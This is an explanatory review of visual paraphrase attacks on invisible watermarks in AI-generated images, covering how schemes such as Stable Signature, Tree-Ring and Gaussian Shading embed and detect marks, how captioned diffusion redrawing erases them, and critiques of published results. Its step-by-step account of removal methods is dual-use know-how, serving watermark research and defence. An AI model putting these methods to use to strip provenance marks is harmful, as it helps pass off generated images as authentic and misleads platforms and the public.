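# Visual paraphrase attacks on watermarks in AI-generated images

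## How invisible image watermarks are embedded and detected

An invisible watermark is a signal in an image that a matching detector can read but a viewer cannot see. Developers of image generators add these signals so that they, or a platform or newsroom, can later recognise a picture as AI-generated. Some schemes also identify the user who requested the picture. A visual paraphrase attack removes the watermark by having AI models redraw the image. One model writes a caption for the picture, and a second model, guided by the caption, produces a similar picture. Barman, Sharma and colleagues (2024) named the attack in *The Brittleness of AI-Generated Image Watermarking Techniques* and tested it on six watermarking schemes.

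The alternative to watermarking is to look for flaws that generators leave by accident. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, reported that the best such detector they knew of caught about half of AI-made images while wrongly flagging roughly one ordinary image in a hundred. At that rate, a platform that receives a billion ordinary images a day would wrongly flag about ten million of them. A deliberate mark can allow a far lower false-positive rate, which is the share of unmarked images that a detector wrongly flags.

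### Diffusion and image-to-image generation

Five of the six schemes came out of deep learning, four of them use diffusion models directly, and so does the attack. A diffusion model learns to undo noise. Training takes real pictures and mixes in random noise, in small steps, until only noise remains. The state after step t is

zₜ = √a · z₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

where z₀ is the clean picture, ε is noise drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), and a falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. A neural network learns to estimate ε from zₜ. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise. At each step the network estimates the noise, the program subtracts it to get a rough guess at the clean picture, and then it puts back slightly less noise than before. Fifty rounds of this is a common setting. A text prompt steers the network's estimates along the way.

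Most text-to-image models do all this on a latent, a compressed numerical representation of the image. An encoder turns images into latents, and a decoder turns latents back into images. *Gaussian Shading* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) used images of 512 by 512 pixels, which in three colours come to 786,432 numbers, and latents of 16,384 numbers.

DDIM, a popular way of running the denoising steps, adds no fresh randomness, so the same starting noise and prompt always give the same picture. It can also be run approximately in reverse to estimate the starting noise from a finished picture, and several watermarks depend on this. The estimate relies on neighbouring steps changing the latent by nearly the same amount. Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, found it good enough even without the prompt.

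An image model can start from an existing picture instead of pure noise. In *SDEdit*, Meng, He and colleagues (2021) took a picture, such as a crude painting in coloured strokes, added a limited amount of noise, and had the model denoise it. The noise hid the fine detail but left the broad layout, and the model filled in new, realistic detail. The output ranges from the unchanged input with no noise to an unrelated picture with full noise. Between these extremes, more noise made the results more realistic but less faithful to the input, and Meng and colleagues proved a bound on the distance from the input that widens as the noise grows. This process, called image-to-image generation, is the second half of a visual paraphrase. Barman and colleagues control how far the redrawn image may depart from the original with a strength, s, that runs from 0 to 1, where the model largely disregards the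 original.

### Marks in the pixels

A pixel-level watermark changes an image's pixel values only slightly. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this by requiring the distance between the marked and unmarked images to stay within a small limit. DwtDctSVD, HiDDeN and Stable Signature all make such small changes, but by different methods.

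DwtDctSVD is the oldest of the six, and Zhao and colleagues describe it as the default watermark of the open image generator Stable Diffusion. It is named after its three main steps. After separating brightness from colour, the scheme applies a discrete wavelet transform (DWT), which splits the brightness image into coarse shapes and finer detail. A discrete cosine transform (DCT) then describes small blocks by frequency coefficients, which measure how strongly each wave pattern appears in the block. Finally, singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks each block into components ranked by size, and the scheme writes the message into these components. According to Barman and colleagues, it uses the middle frequencies as a compromise between keeping the mark invisible and helping it survive ordinary processing.

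In *HiDDeN*, Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) had neural networks learn where to hide a message in a picture. They trained an encoder to add the message and a decoder to read it back, with a layer between them that damaged the picture by blurring, cropping or simulated JPEG compression. They also trained a third network to tell marked pictures from clean ones. Training minimised a weighted sum of the errors in the recovered message, the change to the picture and the third network's success. Real JPEG compression rounds numbers off, which breaks gradient-based training, so they simulated it with a smooth approximation that discards high-frequency coefficients. Decoders trained this way also worked on real JPEG files.

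This kind of training makes a watermark robust mainly to the types of damage it includes. Fernandez and colleagues tested an extractor built on HiDDeN's design. When trained without JPEG compression, it recovered 50% of the bits from compressed images, which is no better than guessing. When trained with compression, it recovered 90%. Cropping did no harm in either case, so some robustness develops without specific training, but a designer can't count on this for an unforeseen attack.

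Stable Signature moves this kind of mark into the generator. A separate watermarking step is easy to skip when anyone can edit the generator's source code, so Fernandez and colleagues wanted a model whose output would always be marked. They first trained a HiDDeN-style encoder and extractor, then discarded the encoder. Next they fixed a 48-bit message and fine-tuned the image decoder, the part of the generator that turns a finished latent into pixels, until the extractor could read the message in its output. A second training term penalised visible differences from the original decoder's images. Fine-tuning took about a minute on one graphics processor and used fewer than 500 images, and the decoder learned to put the signal in textured areas, where it is least noticeable. According to the original paper, the method changes only the decoder and leaves the diffusion process alone, although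 Barman and colleagues describe it as modifying the latent.

### Marks in the starting noise

A semantic watermark shapes the content or layout of the generated image, usually through the starting noise. It can fairly be called invisible or somewhat visible, depending on what the image is compared with. Wen and colleagues call their mark "truly invisible" because no unmarked version of the image exists for a viewer to compare it with. Zhao and colleagues regard semantic marks as somewhat visible because the marked image may differ a good deal from the one the model would otherwise have made.

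Tree-Ring, the scheme of Wen and colleagues, takes the Fourier transform of the starting noise, which expresses the noise as a sum of waves. It overwrites the values around the centre of the transform, which represent the lowest-frequency waves, with a key made of concentric rings, each holding one constant value. It then converts the result back to ordinary noise and generates the picture as usual. To check a picture, the owner inverts the diffusion, takes the Fourier transform of the recovered noise and measures how far the values lie from the key. The key uses rings because rotating a picture also rotates its Fourier transform, which leaves the rings unchanged. This property was not guaranteed to carry over from the picture to the noise behind it, but in the experiments it largely did. Across a set of manipulations including rotation, blurring and JPEG compression, and at a false-positive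 rate of 1%, the detector caught 69% of marked Stable Diffusion images, against 26% for DwtDctSVD.

Tree-Ring is a zero-bit watermark, which means a detector can tell only whether the mark is present. A multi-bit watermark also carries a readable message. An owner can generate different Tree-Ring keys, but *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) cites work published after Tree-Ring which found that detectors have trouble telling the keys apart, so the scheme is poorly suited to identifying individual users.

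ZoDiac, introduced in *Attack-Resilient Image Watermarking Using Stable Diffusion* (Zhang, Bearfield and colleagues, 2024), adds the rings to existing pictures, including photographs. It inverts the picture to find starting noise that would reproduce it, then places the rings in that noise. Because the rings change the generated picture, the program adjusts the noise around them, for up to 100 rounds, until the result again resembles the original. It then blends in some of the original to reach a set level of similarity. Marking one picture took between 45 and 256 seconds. ZoDiac does not fit neatly into either category, because it puts the mark in the starting noise, as a semantic scheme does, but must keep the picture close to a particular original, as a pixel-level scheme does.

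Gaussian Shading, from Yang and colleagues, hides a 256-bit message in the starting noise. The scheme copies the message 64 times, which gives one bit for each of the 16,384 numbers in the latent, and encrypts the copies so that the bits look random. Each noise value is then drawn at random from one half of a bell curve, below zero if its encrypted bit is 0 and above zero if it is 1. Because the encrypted bits split evenly, the values together follow the same bell curve as ordinary noise. Yang and colleagues proved that any efficient test able to separate marked images from unmarked ones would also break the cipher.

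To read the message, the owner inverts the diffusion, notes which half each noise value falls in, decrypts the result, and takes a majority vote over the 64 copies of each bit. The vote lets the message survive a lot of damage. When Yang and colleagues flipped recovered noise values at random and regenerated the picture, the message remained readable as long as they flipped fewer than 40%. But checking an image requires both the key and the model, so an outside party must ask the operator. A successor, *Gaussian Shading++* (2025), includes tests of third-party verification.

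Two claims Barman and colleagues make about the scheme do not match the method Yang and colleagues published: that it adds a scaled copy of the encrypted watermark to the latent, and that its resilience comes from smoothing away fine detail. The "shading" does not involve blurring the image.

### Detection as a statistical test

Damage to a picture corrupts some bits of the message, so a detector cannot insist on a perfect match. It counts matching bits and asks whether the count is too high for chance. Take a 32-bit message. In an unmarked image the extractor has nothing to read, and each bit it returns agrees with the message with probability 0.5, like a coin toss. On average 16 of the 32 will match. The chance of at least 23 matches is the number of ways to pick 23 or more positions out of 32, divided by the number of possible messages:

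43,081,973 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 1.003%

Flagging any image with 23 or more matches, as Zhao and colleagues do, therefore gives a false-positive rate of about 1%. Zhang and colleagues require 24 matches, which lowers the rate to 0.35%. Longer messages allow much stricter rules. With 48 bits, Fernandez and colleagues require 41 matches to keep the rate below one in a million. If the detector compares each image with the signatures of a thousand users, there are a thousand chances of a false match, so keeping the same rate requires 44 matches.

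The arithmetic holds only if the extracted bits behave like fair, independent coin flips. Fernandez and colleagues found that, on ordinary images, some of their extractor's raw bits were biased and some were correlated, so the extractor needed a correction before the formula applied. They warn that HiDDeN's output has the same defect. For such a scheme, the 1% false positive rate is nominal until someone tests the detector on a large set of unmarked images.

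Zero-bit schemes measure a distance instead of counting bits. Tree-Ring's detector converts the distance between the recovered noise and the key into a p-value, the probability that an unmarked image would come at least that close by chance. ZoDiac uses the same test. At nominal false-positive rates of 10%, 5% and 1%, its detector wrongly flagged only 6.2%, 3.0% and 0.4% of unmarked photographs.

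After an attack erases a multi-bit watermark, bit accuracy, the share of message bits that the extractor recovers correctly, should be near 0.5, because the extractor's output is no better than random guessing. An accuracy of 0 would mean that every bit was reversed, and anyone could restore the message by flipping them all. The detection rate, the share of marked images that the detector flags, should instead fall to the false-positive rate. For the same fully erased 32-bit watermark, one paper could therefore correctly report 0.5 and another 0.01. Barman and colleagues report a detection score, η, without making clear which kind of quantity it is.

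### Two tests for a removal attack

Zhao and colleagues count a removal as successful only if the detector fails and the picture keeps a quality comparable to that of the unmarked original. The quality condition excludes trivial attacks such as painting the picture black, which would defeat any detector. Researchers check the first condition with the rates above and the second with several measures of image quality, which can give conflicting results.

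Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the average squared difference between corresponding pixels in decibels, with higher values for closer matches; 30 dB corresponds to a typical difference of about 3% of the full brightness range. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. CMMD, short for CLIP maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two sets of images lie when CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, describes their content, and lower values mean more alike. (Barman and colleagues expand the abbreviation as "continuous Metric Matching Distance".)

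Watermarking itself lowers image quality somewhat on these scales. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, watermarked photographs scored about 38 dB against their originals with DwtDctSVD and about 29 dB with ZoDiac, so ZoDiac, the newer scheme, changes the pixels more. Pixel measures also don't always match what viewers see. Zhao and colleagues found that some attacked images scored well on PSNR and SSIM despite being visibly blurred. A redrawn picture can instead score poorly but look fine, for example when a face has moved slightly to the left. CMMD avoids that problem, but it compares whole sets of images, so it can stay low even when individual pictures lose important details.

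## Experiments with visual paraphrase

Barman and colleagues released their paper as a preprint on 19 August 2024. The PDF carries a 2025 copyright line from AAAI, which runs a large annual AI conference, but the preprint has only one version, and no conference or journal version seems to have appeared in 2025. A team that included some of the same researchers published follow-up work as a preprint in June 2025 and then at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026. The follow-up mainly covers a defence but also retests the attack on existing watermarks.

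### Captioning and redrawing

Microsoft's KOSMOS-2 model first writes a caption for the watermarked image. Stable Diffusion then generates a new image from the watermarked image and the caption. The attacker needs no key or detector and doesn't have to know which watermark the image carries.

The redrawing is the image-to-image process of Meng and colleagues, run on the picture's latent, with a caption added. At each denoising step the network usually estimates the noise twice, once with the caption and once without, and the program combines the two estimates:

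ε̂ = ε₀ + g · (ε₁ − ε₀)

Here ε₀ is the estimate without the caption, ε₁ is the estimate with it, and g is the guidance scale. At g = 1 the program uses ε₁. Higher values exaggerate the difference the caption makes. Barman and colleagues varied the guidance scale and the strength.

Strength sets the point at which the redrawing starts. In the usual implementation, s = 0.4 means the program adds as much noise as the model's schedule prescribes 40% of the way through, then runs the last 40% of the denoising steps. In the earlier formula for zₜ, a is roughly the picture's share of the total variance at that point. In Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, a is about 0.75 at s = 0.2, 0.42 at s = 0.4 and 0.16 at s = 0.6. At s = 1.0 it is about 0.005, so the model relies almost entirely on the caption.

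The noise swamps any faint detail in the image, including a pixel-level watermark, which is faint by design. According to *Diffusion-Based Image Editing* (2025), the noise disrupts the embedded bits, and the model then rebuilds the image mostly from what it has learned about images in general, not from the pixel details that held the watermark. If the watermark was in the texture of a dog's fur, for example, the model replaces that texture with newly generated, plausible fur.

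Adding more noise alters coarser structure, which carries most of a semantic watermark but also the layout of the picture, such as where people stand and how many there are. Past a certain strength, the attack can't remove more of the watermark without also losing more of the picture. *WaTeRFlow* (2025) tested caption-free regeneration on frames of generated video and found that large amounts of noise suppressed watermarks but severely degraded the images. A caption can replace only some of what the noise destroys, since one like "two tennis players on a bench" leaves out who the players are and what they are wearing.

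The published descriptions disagree on whether the second model receives the image or only its caption. The proceedings abstract of the follow-up, *PECCVAI* (Dixit, Aziz and colleagues, 2026), describes giving only the caption to a text-to-image model, while the abstract on the conference's own site describes using both the image and the caption. The experiments must have used both, because strength has no meaning without a starting image. A caption-only attack would also be a trivial way to remove a watermark, since a one-line description can't carry the hidden signal.

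### The 2024 results

Barman and colleagues used images from COCO (photographs of everyday scenes with human-written captions), DiffusionDB (Stable Diffusion images with their users' prompts) and WikiArt (paintings). They tested the watermarking methods DwtDctSVD, HiDDeN, Stable Signature, Tree-Ring, ZoDiac and Gaussian Shading, and compared the paraphrases with four ordinary distortions. Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading can mark an image only while a model is generating it, so the COCO images for these two methods were presumably generated from COCO captions.

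These are the detection scores (η) on COCO for three of the schemes:

| Scheme | Before attack | s = 0.2 | s = 0.4 | s = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature | 1.00 | 0.319 | 0.225 | 0.059 |
| Tree-Ring | 1.00 | 0.473 | 0.394 | 0.097 |
| Gaussian Shading | 1.00 | 0.517 | 0.384 | 0.119 |

Most of the loss comes at the lowest strength, and Stable Signature loses the most. *WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks on watermarks, suggests that this is because regenerating the picture sends it through a different decoder from the one trained to add the mark. Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading place their marks in the initial noise that shapes the picture's layout, and light redrawing keeps most of that layout.

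Barman and colleagues also asked five annotators to rate 1,000 images, and the annotators found the paraphrases most acceptable at s = 0.4. That makes s = 0.4 the most important column, because η drops a lot there and people were still willing to accept the pictures. But a viewer may accept a redrawn street scene even if every face and shop sign is different. Such changes hardly matter in a decorative image but could matter a great deal in a supposed news photograph.

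A low score in the s = 1.0 column is not very informative, because a new picture drawn from the caption would not be expected to contain the old watermark.

### The meaning of η

Barman and colleagues describe a detector that compares its result with a threshold taken from each scheme's original publication. η would then be the share of marked images that the detector still flags, but some of their table captions call the same scores bit accuracy.

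The low scores can't be bit accuracies, because bit accuracy should stop falling near 0.5, the level expected from random guessing. With Stable Signature's 48 bits, a score of 0.059 would mean that fewer than three bits were right in the average image. Random guessing gets three or fewer right about once in 15 billion tries.

The figures are more likely to be detection rates, but Barman and colleagues give no false-positive rate, so a reader can't tell whether 0.059 means that some marks survived or that the detector raises false alarms. The images in the s = 1.0 column retain almost nothing of the marked originals, so the detector should flag them about as often as it flags unmarked images. That would put the false-positive rates at roughly 6% for Stable Signature, 10% for Tree-Ring and 12% for Gaussian Shading, far above the 1% at which Wen and colleagues tested Tree-Ring and the one in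 a million that Fernandez and colleagues set for Stable Signature. Barman and colleagues may have used looser thresholds than the original papers did, or a trace of the marks may survive at s = 1.0.

If the false-positive rates were that high, the 2024 table understates how well the attack works, because some of the images counted as detected at lower strengths would also be false alarms. If Tree-Ring's rate was 9.7%, for example, the share of marks that truly survived at s = 0.4 would be about 33%, not 39%.

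The thresholds also make it hard to rank the schemes. If Barman and colleagues copied each scheme's threshold from its original paper, Stable Signature had to pass a far stricter test than Tree-Ring, which may explain some of the gap between the two.

### Retests by the overlapping team

Six of the seven authors of the follow-up had also worked on the 2024 paper. They have a stake in the results too, since they state that a US patent covers their own defence, which looks better when other schemes fail. Dixit, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Paraphrase Attack Safe and Distortion Free Image Watermarking Technique*, took 100 COCO images and redrew them with Stable Diffusion XL, a larger version of the model, at strengths of 0.1 and 0.2. They report a "watermark detection probability" for each scheme:

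| Scheme | Before attack | s = 0.1 | s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DwtDctSVD | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stable Signature | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Watermark Anything (from Meta) | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| ZoDiac | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

DwtDctSVD's scores of zero are weak evidence that visual paraphrase is effective, because a change in brightness alone lowered its score to 0.01.

In the supplement to the 2026 paper, Dixit and colleagues report further scores at s = 0.2: 0.683 for Tree-Ring, 0.711 for Gaussian Shading, 0.77 for RingID (a successor to Tree-Ring) and 0.128 for VINE, which its designers built to withstand editing by diffusion models. The scores for the three schemes in the 2024 table all rose by about 0.2. The semantic schemes still scored clearly higher after ordinary damage than after paraphrase. Tree-Ring, for example, scored at least 0.92 after brightness changes, rotation, JPEG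 compression and added noise.

The supplement also defines the score, which the 2024 paper did not. The score is bit accuracy for multi-bit schemes and 1 − p for zero-bit schemes, where p is the detector's p-value. Once the watermark is gone, the average of 1 − p should level off near 0.5, as bit accuracy does, because the p-values of unmarked images should be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

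Under this definition, Stable Signature's score of 0.51 means that nothing readable is left, even though it falls about halfway down the scale. Even the 0.59 at s = 0.1 corresponds to only about 28 correct bits out of 48, and a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would need 33.

ZoDiac's average of 0.70 is harder to interpret because it doesn't show how many images a platform's detector would catch. If the mark survived perfectly in 40% of the images and vanished from the rest, which would then score 0.5 on average, the overall average would be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. The average would be the same if every image scored exactly 0.70, but a detector with any sensible threshold would then miss all of them. Tree-Ring's average of 0.683 is ambiguous in the same way.

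Other scores don't fit the definition. VINE hides a multi-bit message, so a score of 0.128 would again mean that the extractor is wrong far more often than random guessing would be. DwtDctSVD's score of 0.00 would mean that the extractor reversed every bit in every image.

The scores at higher strengths are also doubtful. For the three schemes in the 2024 table, the supplement's scores at s = 0.4 and s = 1.0 match the old ones to the third decimal place, which wouldn't happen in independent runs with a different model. The scores at s = 0.2, by contrast, have changed a lot. Dixit and colleagues say elsewhere in the supplement that they paraphrased only at strengths of 0.1 and 0.2, so they probably carried these three schemes' higher-strength scores over from 2024. RingID also has scores at every strength, but those can't have come from the earlier paper, which did not include it. Stable Signature's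 drop from 0.51 at s = 0.2 to 0.225 at s = 0.4 therefore probably reflects a switch between two experiments, and perhaps between two definitions, more than the effect of extra noise.

There are also smaller errors. The supplement reports that scores fall by 73% for Tree-Ring and 85% for Gaussian Shading between s = 0.2 and s = 0.4, but the scores it lists fall by 42% and 46%. In a separate comparison, it gives ZoDiac's detection accuracy under paraphrase as 89% without stating the strength. This figure is higher than ZoDiac's score at the lightest strength in the main results.

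A more serious disagreement is over how much an image can be redrawn and still resemble the original. Dixit and colleagues said they stopped at s = 0.2 because anything stronger yielded images with "minimal resemblance to the source". In 2024 the annotators had preferred s = 0.4, and Barman and colleagues warned of deviation only above 0.8. The supplement recommends strengths up to 0.4 but presents a paraphrase made at 0.6 as acceptable.

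Much of the case against semantic watermarks depends on how strongly a picture can be redrawn and still be useful. If pictures stay useful up to s = 0.4, the 2024 results describe a practical attack on Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, subject to the doubts about η. If the limit is 0.2, the relevant scores are the newer ones of about 0.7, which may or may not mean that a detector fails. The different diffusion models could explain part of the disagreement, but nobody has asked new raters to judge the same pictures redrawn at both strengths.

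### Whether the caption matters

Visual paraphrase differs from earlier regeneration attacks in its use of a caption, but Barman and colleagues didn't measure how much the caption contributes. They didn't run the obvious control, which is to repeat the attack with the same model and strength but a blank caption, and they tried no captioner other than KOSMOS-2. The fall in η could therefore come entirely from the noise and the redrawing.

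The best evidence comes from An and colleagues, who had published *WAVES* seven months earlier. They regenerated images from three collections of 5,000 each, both without any text and with the prompt belonging to each image. They used five strengths and set the detectors to a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The third scheme in their test, StegaStamp, comes from designers who trained it to survive printing and photographing. Average detection rates were as follows:

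| Scheme | Without text | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Tree-Ring | 0.612 | 0.601 |
| StegaStamp | 0.943 | 0.940 |

An and colleagues call the prompted attack "slightly stronger" than the unprompted one. The prompt lowered Tree-Ring's detection rate by about one percentage point and made no difference to Stable Signature's, which had already fallen to the false-positive rate. It did not improve picture quality either. An and colleagues' combined measure of damage for Tree-Ring was 0.323 without the prompt and 0.327 with it.

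The test is only an approximate substitute for the missing control. An and colleagues used existing prompts rather than machine-written captions, although the prompts for the COCO photographs were descriptions written by people and so fairly close to captions. They also used only 40 to 200 noising steps, which correspond to low strengths of roughly s = 0.04 to 0.2 on Stable Diffusion's 1,000-step schedule. The caption should make more difference at higher strengths, where less of the picture survives and the caption guides more of the steps.

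The caption may mainly help keep the picture recognisable while the noise removes the mark, so an attacker could use more noise than would otherwise be tolerable. This idea is reasonable and, if correct, would justify treating visual paraphrase as a separate attack. To test it, people would have to compare pictures regenerated with and without a caption at s = 0.4 or above.

No unrelated group appears to have replicated the captioned attack. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) includes prompted regeneration as a baseline, but it uses the original prompts and the same range of steps as An and colleagues. The closest work to a replication is *Invisible Watermarks* (2024), which reports a caption-free attack on Stable Signature with a single pass of 60 noising steps. The detection rate fell to 0.000, and the area under the curve was 0.562. This area is the chance that the detector scores a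 random marked image above a random unmarked one, so guessing would give 0.5.

These results support the claim that redrawing erases Stable Signature, but they make the 2024 score of 0.319 at s = 0.2 look strange. If that score is a detection rate, nearly a third of the watermarks survived an attack with a caption and more noise, when almost none survived the lighter attacks without captions. Adding a caption and more noise is unlikely to protect a watermark, so the problem is probably in how Barman and colleagues scored detection.

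## Proofs, other regeneration attacks and watermarks built to survive them

Visual paraphrase belongs to a family of regeneration attacks that Zhao and colleagues described in a 2023 paper, revised in 2024. Their attack adds noise to an image and rebuilds it without a caption. They proved that enough noise defeats every possible detector of any pixel-level watermark.

### The removal theorem

The attack takes a marked image x_w and returns

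x̂ = A(φ(x_w) + σ · ε)

Here φ converts the image into a representation such as a latent, ε is Gaussian noise, σ sets its size, and A rebuilds an image from the noisy representation. The theorem doesn't depend on a particular φ or A. For example, φ can leave the pixels as they are, and A can be anything from a classical denoising filter to a diffusion model.

The theorem assumes that the watermark moves the image by a distance of at most Δ, which is the square root of the summed squared changes to all the pixel values. It also assumes that φ multiplies this distance by at most L, so the marked and unmarked images end up no more than LΔ apart. After the attack, any detector with a false-positive rate of ε₁ then misses at least this share of marked images:

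Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − ε₁) − LΔ/σ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

To see why this holds, suppose a detector has exact copies of the image with and without the mark. Noise turns each version into a cloud of possible results. The two clouds have the same shape, and their centres lie at most LΔ apart. The detector has to identify which cloud a single point came from, and only the noise along the line between the centres makes this harder. If σ is larger than LΔ, the clouds overlap so much that the detector does little better than chance. Rebuilding the image doesn't make the mark easier to detect, because it uses only the noised version. A real detector lacks the original image and does worse.

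Zhao and colleagues plot a case with L = 1 and σ = 1.16Δ, so LΔ/σ is 0.862. For a false-positive rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326. Subtracting 0.862 leaves 1.464, and Φ(1.464) is about 0.93, so every detector misses at least 93% of marked images and catches at most 7%. The ceiling on detection rises to 37% with σ = 0.5Δ and to 95% with σ = 0.25Δ, at which point the theorem guarantees very little evasion.

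The condition is stricter than it looks because σ measures the noise in a single number, while Δ measures the watermark's total change to the image. In the paper's tests, DwtDctSVD changed photographs by a typical 1% of the brightness range. Over the 786,432 values of a 512 by 512 colour image, this gives a Δ of about 9.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so adding noise of 1.16 times that size to them would destroy the picture. The guarantee is therefore useful only if φ shrinks the watermark. The heaviest noise in the experiments had a σ of 0.57, so to cap detection at 7%, φ would have to shrink the distance from 9.5 to about 0.5. Zhao and colleagues report that image encoders do shrink existing watermarks substantially, but they concede that a designer could exploit an encoder's weaknesses to make it magnify the watermark instead. The theorem shows that removal is possible in principle, but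 the amount of noise needed has to be found by experiment.

A second theorem covers picture quality. If a denoiser can restore a noised, unmarked image to within some distance of the original with failure probability δ, it can restore the marked image to within the same distance with failure probability at most e^(LΔ/σ)² · √δ. When σ equals LΔ and δ is one in 10,000, this bound is about 2.7%. So a denoiser that reliably restores ordinary images at this noise level will usually restore watermarked ones too. Whether it can restore either depends on the denoiser, and restoration gets harder as σ grows.

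The false-positive rate in the first theorem applies to unmarked images that have been through the same attack, so a detector could still detect traces of the regeneration.

### Why Tree-Ring resisted and later fell

Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on 500 photographs and 500 generated images, with detectors set to a false-positive rate of 1%. It removed over 99% of the marks from DwtDctSVD and two neural schemes, SSL and RivaGAN, though the paper's introduction gives 98% for RivaGAN, with a PSNR above 30 dB. Only a diffusion model with heavy noise removed StegaStamp's marks. This fits the theorem, since a larger Δ requires a larger σ and StegaStamp changes images more than the other three schemes do: its marked photographs scored 28.5 dB against their originals, compared with 39 to 42 dB for the others.

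After regeneration, the detector still found the Tree-Ring watermark in all of the COCO images and 99.8% of the others. The theorem allows for this because it covers only small pixel changes, and Tree-Ring's are large. *Hidden in the Noise* reports a PSNR of about 15 dB between Tree-Ring images and their unmarked counterparts. That pixel distance is about 16 times the change DwtDctSVD makes to an image.

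But the theorem doesn't guarantee that large marks survive, and Zhao and colleagues tested Tree-Ring only lightly. They used up to 200 noise steps against the pixel-level schemes but only 60 against Tree-Ring. After 60 steps, the picture still accounts for about 94% of the variance in the noised latent, compared with 42% in a visual paraphrase at s = 0.4. Relative to the picture, the paraphrase adds nearly five times as much noise. This difference could therefore explain why Tree-Ring survived their attack but not the visual paraphrase, even if the caption played no part.

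Researchers still disagree about how easily semantic watermarks can be removed. In *Exploring Weaknesses of Generative Image Watermarks against Latent Frequency Masking*, Aistov, Abud and colleagues (2026) tested six schemes for diffusion models. Regeneration without a caption cut the average detection rate from 0.97 to 0.51 at a false-positive rate of 1%. Of the attacks they compared, only their own reliably erased Tree-Ring at what they considered reasonable image quality. It replaces some of the latent's low frequencies, which works because Tree-Ring concentrates its mark in a small, predictable region. One version cut detection to 0.1%, with a PSNR of 19.4 dB. A gentler version preserved the image better, with a PSNR of 28.7 dB, but left 38.5% of the marks detectable. The attack needed feedback from the detector to decide which frequencies to replace.

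Gaussian Shading resisted nearly every attack in the same tests because it spreads its message through the whole latent. The two attacks that had some success, rotation and a spectral attack, did poorly on image quality. This resistance is hard to reconcile with the 2024 experiments, in which Gaussian Shading scored 0.384 after visual paraphrase at s = 0.4. Either heavier noise or the unclear scoring could explain the gap.

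### Impossibility beyond small changes

A broader result also covers semantic watermarks. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that an attacker can erase any watermark without knowing the key or the scheme, given two black boxes, called oracles, that the attacker can query at will. The quality oracle checks whether an output is still a good response to the prompt. The perturbation oracle makes a random change that has a reasonable chance of preserving quality.

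The attacker makes one change after another and keeps those that the quality oracle accepts. The proof assumes that, after a feasible number of steps, this random walk produces something close to a random pick from all the good responses. A detector with a low false-positive rate can flag only a small share of those responses, so it will probably miss the one where the walk ends.

The weak point, for images, is that the quality oracle compares the output with the prompt and not with the original picture, so the walk may end at a different picture that fits the prompt equally well. That is enough for someone who wants any unmarked image of a dog on a beach, but not for someone who needs one particular image, such as a fake news photograph that is already circulating. Falahati and Golab, in *Fragile by Design*, make this trade-off explicit by measuring robustness relative to how much the meaning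 changes. They prove that under idealised conditions no watermark can be both robust and imperceptible, and find that watermarks remain fragile even when the paraphraser is imperfect.

Researchers disagree on whether heavy redrawing counts as watermark removal. *Disentangle and Drop* (2026) treats it as regeneration rather than useful removal, because it holds that an attack should keep the visible image close to the original. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) agrees that the result is a different image, but concludes that watermarks should have to survive it. It adds that the attack improves whenever generative models improve, with no extra effort from the attacker. The second view is more relevant to labelling AI-generated images, because a redrawn fake can mislead people just as well as the first version.

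### What guides the redrawing

A caption restores only part of what the noise destroys. Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed more detailed guidance in *Image Watermarks Are Removable Using Controllable Regeneration from Clean Noise*. According to *SHIFT* (2026), their method adds trained components that steer the model by both the meaning and the spatial arrangement of the original, to keep the new image faithful. If the redrawing starts from clean noise, as the title suggests, no part of the watermarked latent carries over directly. A watermark can then survive only if it affects the guidance, as a mark in the layout might.

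MBZUAI's *The watermark that wasn't there* describes a method, presented at CVPR 2026, that renders the same scene from a new viewpoint instead of altering the existing picture. Designers usually test watermarks against compression, cropping, noise and colour shifts, which all alter the existing picture.

The best results for a captioned attack come from the NeurIPS 2024 removal challenge, which gave each team 300 watermarked images in a track where they did not know the watermarking schemes. Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025), in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, won the challenge with image-to-image diffusion guided by captions from ChatGPT. The detectors, set to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, still flagged 4.3% of the attacked images, or about 13 of the 300, compared with 19 for the runner-up. The winners also beat the runner-up on image quality,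 scored by combining eight measures.

Unlike the 2024 study of visual paraphrase, the challenge had a stated false-positive rate and independent scoring. It is strong evidence that a captioned attack can work without knowledge of the watermarking scheme. It is weaker evidence about how much the captions contributed, because the team also sorted the images by visible traces of the watermarks and tuned the attack for each group. Teams could also submit to the leaderboard up to five times a day, which gave them feedback that an attacker facing a private detector would not have.

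In the other track, where the teams knew the schemes, Shamshad and colleagues removed a variant of Tree-Ring by shifting the image slightly sideways, without any regeneration. A watermark that survives regeneration can still fail against simpler attacks.

### PECCAVI and stable regions

Dixit and colleagues designed PECCAVI to withstand visual paraphrase. The program paraphrases an image five times, uses a saliency detector to find the most eye-catching regions in each version, and keeps the regions that stay in roughly the same place. It then marks patches there with ring patterns, much as Tree-Ring and ZoDiac do, and adds another patch at a random location. Finally, it adds a layer of noise meant to stop attackers from finding the marked regions with their own saliency detector.

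They compared PECCAVI with ZoDiac on 100 COCO images. The table shows the results for three saliency detectors, each set to keep the top 30% of the image:

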